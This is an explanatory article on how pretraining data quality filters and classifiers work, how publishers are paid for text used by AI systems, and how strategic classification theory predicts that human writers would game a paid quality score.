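# What happens to pretraining data quality filters when text is paid for by its quality

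## How do AI developers decide which web text is good enough to train on?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of existing writing, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit. This first and largest stage is called pretraining. Later stages, called post-training, turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions.

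Much of the text for pretraining comes from the public web, but most of the public web is poor training material, such as menus, adverts, cookie notices, spam and copies of the same article. Developers discard most of it before training starts, using software because there are billions of pages, too many for people to read. A central part of that software is the quality classifier, a small trained model that scores each page on how useful it looks as training text. Developers remove pages that score below some threshold.

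No known scheme pays authors according to these scores. If AI companies introduced one, writers and publishers would have a reason to write for the classifier instead of the reader, and the score might no longer measure what it does now. How worrying that is depends on what the score measures, which developers decided indirectly.

### One page's way through the pipeline

Before developers can judge a web page, a crawler, a program that follows links and downloads what it finds, has to fetch it. Some AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers. Many publicly documented training sets start instead from Common Crawl, a free archive that has taken snapshots of the web since 2007. Common Crawl prioritizes hosts (roughly, websites) mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely links connect one host to all the others. Centrality is a poor guide to the quality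 of a host's text. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) compared how much of each host Common Crawl fetches with the share of that host's pages that pass a strict quality filter. Across 5.7 million hosts, the rank correlation was −0.08, which is almost zero.

The crawler brings back raw HTML, in which the repair instructions sit among navigation bars and tracking code. An extraction program pulls out the main text, and the choice of program affects how well the trained model performs. In *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained otherwise identical models on the output of three extraction methods. The models trained on text from two dedicated tools scored at least 2.5 points higher, averaged over 22 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), than the model trained on the ready-made text files that Common Crawl supplies.

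Developers next filter pages with rules. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, published all of theirs for FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from the company Hugging Face. A blocklist removes adult sites by their addresses. A language classifier estimates how likely each page is to be in English, and FineWeb keeps only pages that score at least 0.65. It also drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if 10% or more of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if about two thirds of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The team chose these three rules from sixteen candidates by training a model on each version of the data. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. A puncture guide in ordinary paragraphs passes them easily, but the same guide written as a bare list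 of tools and steps might not.

Deduplication removes copies. Exact copies are easy to find; for near-copies most pipelines use a technique called MinHash. FineWeb's version cuts each page into every run of five consecutive words and passes the runs through 112 hash functions, each of which turns a run into a number. The program stores only the smallest number that each function produces. Two pages with most of their runs in common will tend to share these minimums. FineWeb sorts the 112 values into 14 groups of eight and treats two pages as duplicates if any one group matches completely. If *s* is the share of five-word runs that two pages have in common, the chance of a match is

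1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

which comes to about 77% for pages that overlap by three quarters and about 5% for pages that overlap by half.

Removing more duplicates did not always improve the data. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all their snapshots at once, the 10% of a 2013 crawl that remained was worse than the 90% they deleted. It contained more adverts and more incoherent lists of keywords. People copy good pages more than bad ones, so a page with no copies is slightly more likely to be bad. For FineWeb, the researchers ended up deduplicating each snapshot separately.

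The order of the steps varies between projects, though *FLUX* (2026) describes the core design as largely the same. In two projects, these steps removed most of the documents. The public corpus behind the model Olmo 3 began as 252.6 billion documents. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), rules and language filtering left 38.8 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports a similar fall, from 184.9 billion raw documents to 41.4 billion after exact deduplication alone, and then to 39.1 billion after a blocklist.

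### Two classifiers from 2024

The quality classifier is the first step that assesses whether the puncture page is any good. It computes a score *s*(*d*) for each document *d*, and the developer keeps the document if *s*(*d*) ≥ *τ*, a chosen threshold. Some developers set *τ* as a fixed number. Others set it as a percentile, such as the top tenth, so whether a page is kept also depends on how other pages score.

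Two quality classifiers from 2024 shaped most later designs. Newer classifiers outperform them, but these two show most clearly what a quality score is.

The DCLM classifier uses fastText, an old and very fast method. It represents a page as the average of learned vectors for its words and pairs of neighbouring words, then uses a linear formula to turn that average into a number between 0 and 1. It doesn't check whether statements are true or whether one step of an argument follows from another. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents, half positive and half negative, which they labelled by source, without anyone labelling individual pages as good or bad. The positives came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers for training AI assistants, and from popular posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The negatives were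 random web pages that had survived rule-based filtering. The score therefore measures how much a page resembles assistant answers and well-liked Reddit explanations rather than ordinary web text.

This recipe worked surprisingly well, averaging 41.0 across 22 benchmarks with a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the top 10% of pages. Using Wikipedia as the positive examples instead gave 35.7, and using a mix resembling the one behind GPT-3 gave 37.5. Keeping more pages also lowered the score, to 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. In a separate comparison with smaller models, asking a language model whether each page was helpful also did worse than fastText.

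To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt added points for each criterion a page met. It also emphasized primary and middle school knowledge, because otherwise abstracts of research papers tended to get the highest grades. Running a model of that size over all 15 trillion tokens would be very expensive, so the team trained a small one to predict Llama's grades. An embedding model converts each page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression predicts the grade from the list. On 50,000 pages held back for checking, the small model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 82% at the chosen threshold. That score measures agreement only with Llama's grades, not with the judgment of teachers or any other outside standard.

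The filter kept text with a predicted grade of at least 3 after rounding, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (2025) notes that a threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion. The stricter threshold gave the best balance between results on tests of knowledge and reasoning and results on other tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model must pick the sensible ending for an everyday scene. The filter also raised the share of text about education and history and lowered the share about business, entertainment and travel.

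Developers still relied on both classifiers in 2026. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists FineWeb-Edu among its training sources. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the DCLM classifier as widely used but criticize it for keeping too little text about programming.

### How much the classifiers disagree

Two good classifiers can disagree about most of the pages they choose, which suggests that quality is more than one thing. In *Nemotron-CC*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran the two 2024 classifiers, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, on the same Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 11.4 million pages that at least one classifier rated as high quality, both chose 10.1%, FineWeb-Edu alone chose 35.4%, and DCLM alone chose 54.4%.

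The same split appears when comparing websites. Su and colleagues listed the 1,000 domains that supplied the most high-scoring pages under each classifier, and only 368 domains appear on both lists. Dictionaries and encyclopaedias rank near the top for FineWeb-Edu, while LiveJournal, fan fiction and film databases rank higher under DCLM. Some entries are hard to explain by any standard of quality, such as a domain found only on the FineWeb-Edu list whose name advertises wholesale Adidas shoes.

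Ostendorff scored pages in many languages and found that classifiers differed on whether English or non-English hosts scored higher. DCLM's classifier gave the typical non-English host 0.29 and the typical English host 0.0005, while one of NVIDIA's classifiers tended to score English hosts higher. DCLM's classifier was trained on English text, and its scores for other languages are close to meaningless as a measure of quality. Pipelines that filter by language first avoid this problem.

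Su and colleagues responded to the disagreement by combining classifiers. They trained two new ones in the FineWeb-Edu manner, with grades from two different large models, and added DCLM's. Each classifier ranks all the pages and sorts them into 20 equal buckets, from 0 to 19. A page's final score is the highest of its three bucket numbers:

*q*(*d*) = max(*b*₁(*d*), *b*₂(*d*), *b*₃(*d*))

A page counted as high quality if at least one of the three classifiers ranked it highly. This raised the share of high-quality text to 25%, compared with 9% to 14% for each classifier alone, and slightly improved average benchmark results. The rule is harmless when nobody is writing to score well on the classifiers, but it would be lenient if payment depended on the result.

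The team then tested how useful each bucket was for training. They took a partly trained model, continued its training for 50 billion tokens with about a third of the text drawn from one bucket, and repeated this for each bucket. Bucket 19 gave much better results than the rest. Buckets 12 to 18 were nearly indistinguishable, so a page could move up six buckets within that range without becoming noticeably more useful to the model. Based on these results, the team grouped the 20 buckets into five tiers, from low to high.

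### Filters since 2025

The hard cut between "keep" and "drop" has since softened. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, built Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Its quality classifier is again fastText, with the two DCLM sources and two collections of chatbot conversations as positive examples. A second classifier first sorts every page into one of 24 topics. *Olmo 3* explains that the pages within each topic are then divided into 20 quality tiers, which makes 480 bins. The puncture page is now compared with other pages on its own topic rather than with physics lectures.

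Each topic then gets its own curve, which sets how often the training run repeats text from each tier. The score below which pages are dropped therefore differs by topic, and above it, higher-scoring pages are repeated more often. In one published example, the training run drops the bottom 40% of pages and uses the top 5% seven times, a maximum the team found by experiment. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) similarly repeats NVIDIA's high tier three times, uses the medium-high tier once and leaves the medium tier out.

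The most recent pipeline with detailed public documentation is the one for Beam, a model that the company Reflection released in November 2026. The pipeline, described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), starts from 245 billion raw pages, some from Common Crawl and some from commercial suppliers. It separates mathematics, code and science from general English before most of the filtering, because the standard rules recognise them poorly and would have deleted 80 to 88% of Beam's finished technical text. Deduplication cuts the general English text from 101 trillion tokens to 47 trillion, rules then cut it to 15 trillion, and the quality classifier cuts it to 6.7 trillion.

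Reflection built that classifier by having a strong language model label several hundred thousand pages "keep" or "drop" and training a small model on the labels. It had first tested the two 2024 classifiers on a small set of hand-picked difficult cases, where DCLM's scored an AUC of 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu's 0.52. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random good page above a random bad one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Reflection's own classifier scored 0.91, but some of that gap exists because the test used Reflection's idea of quality. Stronger evidence comes from models that Reflection trained on text ranked by each classifier. Those trained on DCLM's ranking needed 1.35 times as much computation as those trained on Reflection's to predict held-out web text equally well.

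For Beam, Reflection kept the top nine of twenty quality tiers. Keeping only the top three had worked best in small experiments, and keeping the top six had worked best in larger ones, so Reflection guessed that a full-size run would need even more variety. The cutoff depends partly on how much text the developer needs. A publisher's seventh-tier page might be worth including for one model and worthless for another, even if its text hasn't changed.

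Everything above comes from organisations that chose to publish their methods. In 2024 Penedo and colleagues called data curation strategies "closely guarded trade secrets", and Li and colleagues observed that developers were disclosing less about their training sets, even for models whose weights anyone can download. Beam's report is unusually detailed, but its page parser is proprietary and its classifier has not been released. None of the pipelines above belongs to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose models lead the field, and how those companies would treat a page about punctures is largely guesswork. Their filters are probably similar to the published ones in some ways. Penedo and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3, both released without their training data, relied on classifiers for educational content much like their own.

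### Rewriting

Developers choose among pages and also rewrite them, using a language model to rephrase a document while keeping its content. Rewriting is now an established part of preparing training text.

Su and colleagues had a mid-sized model paraphrase the lowest-tier pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove noise and errors. For top-tier pages, the model also produced question-and-answer pairs, condensed versions, extracts of factual knowledge and lists of key points. These extra formats provided more good text to train on, since a model gains less each time it sees the same page. In total, they generated about 1.9 trillion tokens. Replacing low-tier pages with their paraphrases raised the average benchmark score from 52.5 to 54.0, and replacing half the repetitions of top-tier pages with rewritten versions raised it from 55.8 to 56.7. Scores on some individual tests fell slightly,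 possibly because the rewriting had introduced mistakes. They did not check the rewritten text for accuracy or faithfulness to the originals.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA produced another 2.1 trillion tokens by rewriting pages in the medium-high tier. The Olmo team tested NVIDIA's rewritten text for midtraining, a shorter stage after the main run that uses more carefully chosen material. The team kept only the question-and-answer pairs; the other four kinds it tried did worse than natural text.

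A developer who can use a model to rewrite any page as textbook prose has little reason to pay an author for that style. But NVIDIA instructs its rewriting model to add nothing that is absent from the original, so the model can't supply substance, such as a trick for finding a slow leak from someone who has found many. Paying by a score that responds mainly to style would therefore reward style rather than substance, and publishers could raise their scores by paying for rewriting themselves.

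### What the scores have been tested on

Almost all the evidence that these scores are meaningful comes from training models and testing them. Penedo and colleagues compared more than 70 small models that were identical except for their training data. FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Li and colleagues ran 416 such experiments and concluded that human judgements of quality have only limited value for finding good training data. Ostendorff accordingly defines a document's quality as its usefulness for pretraining, as predicted by a classifier. He calls this only a proxy for benchmark performance, not a property of the document itself.

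As support for filtering, this is strong evidence. As support for paying authors by score, it is much weaker, for two reasons.

Every experiment on these filters tested text in bulk. Billions of tokens that score above a filter's cutoff train a better model than billions chosen without regard to score. This can be true even if the score of any particular page is badly wrong, because errors average out over that much text. An author's payment, however, would depend on the scores of particular pages.

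The other, more serious reason is that the pages in these experiments came from people who had never heard of the classifier. Someone who wrote "the reason this happens is" was usually about to give a reason, so the phrase was a fair sign of an explanation and a classifier could use it. The experiments show that pages with such signs are more useful on average, but not that adding the signs to a page makes it more useful. Payment would reward people for adding them. Although the people who wrote these pages weren't writing for the classifiers, people have long written web pages for search engines, and the Olmo team discards any PDF in which spam and search-optimisation keywords make up more than 0.4% of the words.

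Quality classifiers can give high scores to text that isn't useful, even when nobody is trying to game them. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA translated web pages from nine languages into English and kept those that its classifiers rated in the top two tiers. After training had begun, the team noticed that the high-scoring text included adverts and everyday small talk. The classifiers had learned from ordinary web English, which differs slightly from machine-translated English. Before releasing the dataset, NVIDIA used a large language model to check the translations again. This removed about 10.6% of the tokens, and benchmark results improved slightly.

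## Is anyone paid for the quality of text that AI systems use?

AI companies pay some publishers for text, and a few of the newest schemes try to pay more for pages that are more useful to an AI system when it answers a question or carries out a task. This is different from how useful a page is for pretraining, and no known scheme pays by a pretraining classifier's score. However, Google and a few start-ups are running experiments similar enough to give some idea of how publishers would respond to such a scheme.

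### Licence fees and tolls

The largest documented payments are flat licence fees. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's deal with News Corp is worth more than $250 million over five years. A list kept by Rob Kelly, a podcast host who once ran a magazine company's licensing business, includes a $100 million arrangement between Google and The New York Times. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) draws on that list.

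A flat fee usually covers a whole archive. The publisher earns the same whatever the quality of its next article, at least until the contract comes up for renewal, so the fee gives writers no reason to improve their work. The size of the fee probably depends more on bargaining power than on quality. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) describes these deals as going mostly to publishers with national or global names, which are also the most able to sue. Local newspapers and individual writers are almost absent from the market.

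Smaller sites can instead charge AI companies by the page through Pay Per Crawl, a product in closed beta from Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors. The site owner sets a price of at least $0.001 for each page that an AI company's crawler fetches, and Cloudflare collects the money. Rijo calculates that a million fetches at the minimum price would bring in $1,000 before Cloudflare takes its undisclosed share. Cloudflare has not named any AI companies that pay.

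An AI company pays the same toll whether it trains on the page, throws it away or answers a thousand questions from a stored copy. It also pays before it has read the page, so the price can't depend on how a classifier would score the text. Scores could still affect sales indirectly, because a developer that had already scored some of a site's pages might use the results to decide whether to buy the rest.

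Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models*, lists a second Cloudflare product called Pay Per Use. In general, pay-per-use means that a buyer pays for a particular permitted use of a page, such as summarising it. TollBit, a start-up that runs a marketplace for publishers' content, lets sellers vary their prices by publication date, site section and keyword. Its co-founder Toshit Panigrahi says in Digiday's *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?* that breaking news, paywalled articles, local news and academic papers cost more there. These prices reflect a crude judgement of the worth of whole categories, so a poor local news story and an excellent one can carry the same price.

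### Paying for what a page contributes

Several companies want to pay for each page's contribution to a particular answer, which the trade press calls "pay per value". Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer of the publishing company Raptive, told Digiday that payment would depend on how much a piece of content contributed to a query and how much that query was worth. A page that helped someone choose an investment would earn more than one that helped someone rank Pokémon.

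Microsoft has been trying to build payment for quality into its marketplace for publishers' content, but little is settled. After its pilot partners had spent six months working on prices, Nikhil Kolar, a vice-president at Microsoft AI, told Digiday that the structure was still "extremely complex". If every use of every page were priced separately, buyers couldn't predict their bills. Another company, ProRata, also promises publishers a share of revenue, but The Media Copilot reports that, as far as Kelly knows, it has yet to pay them.

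Parallel Web Systems, a start-up led by the former Twitter chief executive Parag Agrawal, has the most specific method. In May 2026 it launched Index, a platform that estimates how much each source contributed to a task completed by an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step work for a user). Fortune, a partner in the scheme, reported that Index uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint result among the participants.

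Suppose an agent uses two pages to work out how to repair a bicycle tyre. Its work would be worth 6 cents to the user with only the first page, 4 cents with only the second, and 8 cents with both. A page's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every order in which the pages could be added. The first page adds 6 cents if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its payment is 5 cents. The second page adds 4 cents if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its payment is 3 cents. The payments add up to the full 8 cents.

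If the pages are instead identical, and the work is worth 6 cents with either or both, each page earns 3 cents. A page therefore earns more when it contains something the other sources lack. An ugly page with the only known fix for a rare valve could earn more than a well-written explanation of how to patch a tube, because hundreds of other pages also explain how to patch a tube. The quality classifiers described earlier could easily rank the tube page higher, since they don't check whether a page adds anything to the rest of the corpus.

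Each additional source doubles the number of combinations, so an exact calculation soon becomes impractical and Parallel has to estimate. At launch, the company only planned to pay publishers this way, and the method would at first apply only to agents that use Parallel's own tools. No payment amounts are public.

### Google's AI contribution pilot

Google's pilot matters more because it has already paid publishers and Google could extend it to a large part of the web. Schwartz first noticed it in April 2026 (*Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI*). In June, Erickson confirmed for Google that it was testing payments to websites that help keep AI answers fresh and factual (*Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*).

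The pilot covers the Gemini app and two features of Google Search, AI Overviews and AI Mode. All three can use grounding, which means retrieving web pages and giving them to the model as material for its answer. A publisher earns money when Google judges that the publisher's content contributed significantly to the answer.

Google's help text, quoted in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026), says that web content counts towards payment only when it is used at the stage where it can influence what the model writes. If someone asks Gemini how to find a slow puncture and the model builds its answer from a cycling site's guide, the guide can qualify. If Google instead uses the guide after the model has written the answer, to confirm a fact or add a link, that use earns nothing, so a visible citation doesn't guarantee payment.

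Publishers get very little information about how their payments are calculated. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes screenshots of the payment panel in Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners. The panel shows a monthly sum and some history, but no detailed explanation of the calculation. Participants also told reporters that their payments rise and fall from month to month without a stated reason.

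About 100 publishers were taking part by late September, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Schwartz quotes the amounts that its sources gave:

- One early participant earns more than $1 million a year.
- Another had earned $50,000 to $60,000 in the few months since it joined.
- Some smaller sites had earned less than $1,000 over several months.
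- For several small and midsize sites, the payments came to less than 0.1% of advertising revenue.

At that last rate, a site with $500,000 a year in advertising revenue would get less than $500, too little to justify rewriting the site. A payment of more than $1 million a year, however, could justify hiring people to work out what the system rewards.

According to the same report from The Information, some publishers see the pilot as a chance to learn what content Google's AI rates highly and to adapt their own to match. They were already considering this even though the payments were small and the formula was secret. This is only what some participants told a reporter, and there is no evidence yet that anyone has changed their writing.

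For now, publishers would find it difficult to work out what the formula rewards. A publisher can change its articles and watch whether its monthly payment rises, but the payment also changes when people ask different questions, competitors publish something or Google adjusts its method. *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that participants have noticed that subjects with devoted audiences and little competing coverage, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more. A measure of contribution should produce roughly this pattern, because pages on those subjects have few substitutes. But the pattern would also appear if Google simply used those sites more often, so it doesn't reveal much about the formula.

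Google may well use a quality score in the calculation. If it does, it scores pages that its search system has already retrieved for a particular question. A pretraining filter scores a page once, before anyone has asked a question, and gets no feedback on whether the page turned out to be useful.

### Why pretraining earns less attention

Roxanne Carter, Google's head of public policy for copyright, told British lawmakers that the company does not believe it needs a licence to train on web pages without a paywall. According to Digiday's *The Rundown*, Google regards training as statistical analysis of text instead of copying or retrieval. Google will pay for access to material it can't otherwise get, such as archives and private datasets. In a policy paper quoted by Press Gazette, it describes deals for specialised, non-public content as the kind most likely to last.

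The wider market seems to be moving in the same direction. Most of the licensing deals announced in 2024 included training. By Kelly's count, reported in The Media Copilot, training is now the emphasis in about 40 to 50% of deals, while payment for use in answers is catching up. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because a deal can include training without emphasising it. Kelly also doubts that AI companies have run out of text to train on or will stop buying it.

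Brookings objects to treating training and retrieval as separate markets. It argues that a model can write a good answer from a retrieved page only because it learned to write from publishers' work, so paying only for retrieval leaves publishers unpaid for that earlier contribution. Many publishers would agree that they deserve payment for both, but the argument doesn't change what they can currently sell. Google pays nothing for including an open web page in Gemini's training data, so the page's author has no direct financial reason to care how Google's pretraining filter rates it.

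The law could change that. Brookings notes that a study for the European Parliament recommends statutory licensing, in which developers could use works without negotiating for each one but would owe royalties set by a regulator. Someone would have to divide the royalties among an enormous number of pages, and measuring what each page contributed to a finished model would be very expensive. Developers already calculate a quality score for nearly every page that survives the earlier filters, so a regulator might turn to those scores as a cheaper method. The study does not propose this, but it is one plausible way that payment by quality score could begin.

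### Proposals to price training data

Researchers have come closer than companies to the idea of paying for text by its quality. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a formula for pricing training data that combines a quality score with estimates of how much the data improves a model. The formula is meant to replace the common practice in data markets of multiplying a dataset's row count by a rough quality coefficient.

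Their quality score needs no training run. It has three parts, each between 0 and 1:

quality = 0.4 × density + 0.3 × coherence + 0.3 × richness

Density is how poorly, on average, a very simple model predicts each token from the two before it. Coherence averages nine mechanical checks, such as whether brackets are balanced and whether the number of quotation marks is even. Richness is higher when a text's sentences use different words. None of the three scores reflects whether the text is true or well explained. Shuffling the words of a puncture-repair guide would probably raise its density, because the order would be harder to predict, without changing the results of most of the nine checks.

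The other ingredients try to capture usefulness more directly. The main one is proxy gain. The buyer trains a small model on everybody's data, trains it again without one seller's data and compares the results:

*G*ᵢ = *V*(all sources) − *V*(all sources except *i*)

Here *V* measures how well the small model does on a set of test examples. The framework adds a Shapley value and an influence score, which uses calculus to estimate how each training example affects the model's errors without retraining it. A weighted average of all four gives a value *v* between 0 and 1, with the quality score supplying a quarter of the weight. The price is then

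price = base rate × number of tokens × (1 + *βv*)

where *β* sets how large the premium for value can be.

Xu and colleagues tested this on a very small scale. They took 12 training examples from each of three public datasets for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set) and divided each dozen among four imaginary sellers. The small model was a simple classifier instead of a language model. Ranking the sellers by proxy gain gave a correlation of 0.986 with the reference ranking, but the reference ranking was also calculated from proxy gain. The researchers acknowledge that this checks only whether their method is consistent with itself.

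The quality score did badly even by that generous standard. Its average correlation with usefulness was 0.105. For mathematical reasoning it was −0.531, meaning that sellers with higher-scoring text tended to be less useful. Mixing all four measures gave 0.483, much worse than proxy gain alone. With only three examples per seller, these figures can't settle much, but they suggest that a plausible quality formula can favor the less useful sellers in a particular subject.

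Another weakness of the price formula is that padding a text can raise its price. When the researchers duplicated some noisy text to test whether extra volume would skew the results, the original best source still had the highest combined value. But the price also rises with the number of tokens. A 1,000-token guide with *v* = 0.6 and *β* = 1 sells for 1,600 times the base rate. If its author pads it to 2,000 tokens and its value falls to zero, it sells for 2,000 times the base rate. With *β* at 1 or below, doubling the length of a text never lowers its price, however bad the added half is.

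Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models*, approached the problem as economists. In their model, buyers and sellers can both see an estimate of how much each dataset would improve the buyer's AI model. The seller sets a price, and the buyer chooses which datasets to buy within a budget. With one buyer and one seller, the best price for the seller is

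*p*\* = min(*u*, *b*)

where *u* is what the data is worth to the buyer and *b* is the buyer's budget. If the data is worth 2 and the buyer has only 1 to spend, the price is 1.

The argument that a buyer with bargaining power would agree to pay the maximum depends on sellers leaving the market when they feel underpaid. In the simulations, each round in which a seller is paid half the fair price halves the chance that the seller comes back, so after five such rounds the chance is only about 3%. Over 100 simulated rounds, fair pricing gave the buyer with more money the greatest total benefit, while the buyer with less money did worse at first and gained only later.

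That result follows quite closely from the assumption about sellers. Someone who labels medical questions for money might well stop when the pay is bad, but a blogger who writes for readers will probably continue. So far, AI companies have been able to take much of that work without paying.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether estimates of value help buyers choose training examples. They simulated purchases of mathematics, medical diagnosis and physical reasoning examples for three small language models. One estimate was based on word overlap with the target task and the other on influence. Buyers that used either estimate generally got better models than buyers that valued every example equally, which is evidence that the estimates are informative about fine-tuning data. They leave pretraining data to future work.

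The sellers in these simulations can change their prices or leave, but they can't change their data. As in the experiments on filters, nobody wrote the text with the scoring method in mind. The framework recommends letting sellers see the estimates, and real sellers who saw them could edit their text and see how the estimates changed. Sellers could therefore tailor their text to measures of contribution as well as to quality scores.

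Crypto-based data networks, which reward people with digital tokens for contributing data, are a natural place to try paying automatically by score. Xu and colleagues have described, but not built, part of such a system. In their design, a seller could use a cryptographic proof to show that a text's quality score exceeds a threshold without revealing the text, and a blockchain could store a permanent record. It is uncertain whether any existing network already pays by a pretraining classifier's score. There are many small projects of this kind, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier is free to download, so one could have adopted it without attracting much attention.

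### Rewards without payment

Some people would like their text in a training corpus even if they weren't paid. The Media Copilot reports that HubSpot, a software company, cares more about the subscribers it gets in return than about how much of its content AI companies take. Yelp's deal with OpenAI puts a button for requesting a quote inside ChatGPT's answers, so a search for a plumber can lead to a sale. Kelly thinks small publishers mostly want people to discover them.

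Brookings reports that publishers with licensing deals once got far more clicks from AI products than other publishers did, but the advantage had nearly vanished by the end of 2025, as click-through rates fell to about a sixth of their earlier level. A company that sells a product may not need the click, because if a chatbot recommends its tyre sealant by name, the customer can buy it in a shop.

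Much of the effort to win such recommendations, known as generative engine optimisation, goes into the pages that AI systems retrieve while answering. Pretraining offers another route, because a model trained on many approving descriptions of one sealant might recommend it without looking anything up, even to customers who had never heard of the brand. The sealant's manufacturer therefore already benefits from getting those descriptions past the quality filter. It can benefit more if they score higher, because pipelines like Olmo 3's repeat the highest-scoring pages.

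This incentive is probably weak now. The manufacturer can't see its score at the leading companies or find out whether its pages reached the training set, and it may wait many months for the next model. Changing a page that a chatbot retrieves can produce a visible result much sooner. But the manufacturer's motive is more worrying than that of an author who wants to be paid, because a high score is useful to the manufacturer only if the model also learns to favor its sealant, whereas the author may not care what the model learns.

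## What does theory predict when a classifier's score earns money?

Computer scientists have a standard model of how people behave when a classifier decides whether they get something they want, such as a loan or a school place. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces it with the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books tend to do better. If the school starts using the number of books to choose its pupils, parents can buy books that nobody reads, and the number soon predicts very little about how well a child will do.

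This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: once people aim at a measure, it stops being a good measure. The same could happen to a quality score. Goodhart's law doesn't cover how bad the damage will be, but we can estimate that with the model by comparing what a higher score earns with what it costs.

### The developer moves first

The developer begins by publishing a classifier *f*, which gives a document 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Each producer (a writer or publisher) then studies the classifier and decides which version of the document to submit. If passing earns a payment *p*, and turning document *d* into version *d*′ costs *c*(*d*, *d*′), the producer's best response is the version that makes the most money:

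best response to *f* = the *d*′ that maximises *p* · *f*(*d*′) − *c*(*d*, *d*′)

A producer whose page already passes doesn't change it. Any other producer finds the cheapest version that would pass, and makes it only if doing so costs less than *p*.

The developer can anticipate how people will respond and publish a classifier that will sort pages correctly once they have. Hardt and colleagues proved that a developer can efficiently find a classifier close to the best possible one when costs have a simple structure, in which each version has its own price and a change costs the difference, like going from 50 books to 100. For arbitrary costs the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. The costs of altering text probably have a less simple structure than the costs of buying books.

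They also tested the idea on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. Some features of a review, such as the number of words, were easy for a spammer to change. Other changes, such as removing a link, would defeat the purpose of the spam. A classifier designed around these differences beat a standard one even when simulated spammers did only a little gaming and the estimates of how hard each feature was to change were partly wrong. DCLM's classifier would be hard to protect this way, because most of the words it relies on are easy to change.

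### A page worth 50 cents

Suppose a developer scores pages from 0 to 5, accepts those that score at least 3, and pays $0.50 for each accepted page. (The scale resembles FineWeb-Edu's, but the price is invented.) Suppose also that altering a page raises its score without changing its worth, so the original score is the right one.

If a page earns 50 cents for scoring at least 3, and raising its score by one point costs $2, then only pages scoring between 2.75 and 3 are worth altering. The owner of a page at 2.9 spends 20 cents and makes a profit of 30 cents. The owner of a page at 2 would have to spend $2 to earn 50 cents, so leaves it alone. The filter therefore accepts some pages it should have rejected, but they were nearly good enough before they were altered.

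If raising a page's score by one point costs only $0.20, the same payment covers an increase of two and a half points. Every page scoring above 0.5 is then worth altering, so the filter accepts almost any page.

The standard remedy is to raise the threshold by the payment divided by the cost of a point:

new threshold = 3 + 0.50 / 2 = 3.25

The page at 2.9 would now need 70 cents of work to earn 50 cents, so its owner gives up. A page at 3.1 needs 30 cents of work, so its owner still does it. The pages that pass are once again the ones that started above 3.

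At 20 cents a point, the same calculation gives a threshold of 5.5, which is above the top of the scale. The strictest threshold the developer can set is 5, and every page that started above 2.5 can profitably reach it. That is still much better than accepting everything above 0.5. But if the cost falls to 10 cents a point, a 50-cent payment covers raising a page from the bottom of the scale to the top, and no threshold can separate good pages from bad ones. The developer could also cut the payment. At 20 cents a point, paying 5 cents a page leads to no more gaming than paying 50 cents did at $2 a point, though 5 cents is also a poor reward for writing something good.

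Even when the remedy works, it suits a school better than an AI developer. The school wants to know which children were promising before their parents bought the books. The developer trains on the altered text, so a filter that accepts exactly the right pages can still fill the corpus with phrases that people added to raise their scores.

### Cheap rewriting

Language models make it cheaper to alter text. At a price of $5 per million tokens, having a model rewrite a 1,000-token page costs half a cent. The score gain depends on the classifier, but a rewrite that raised the score by a quarter of a point would cost 2 cents per point.

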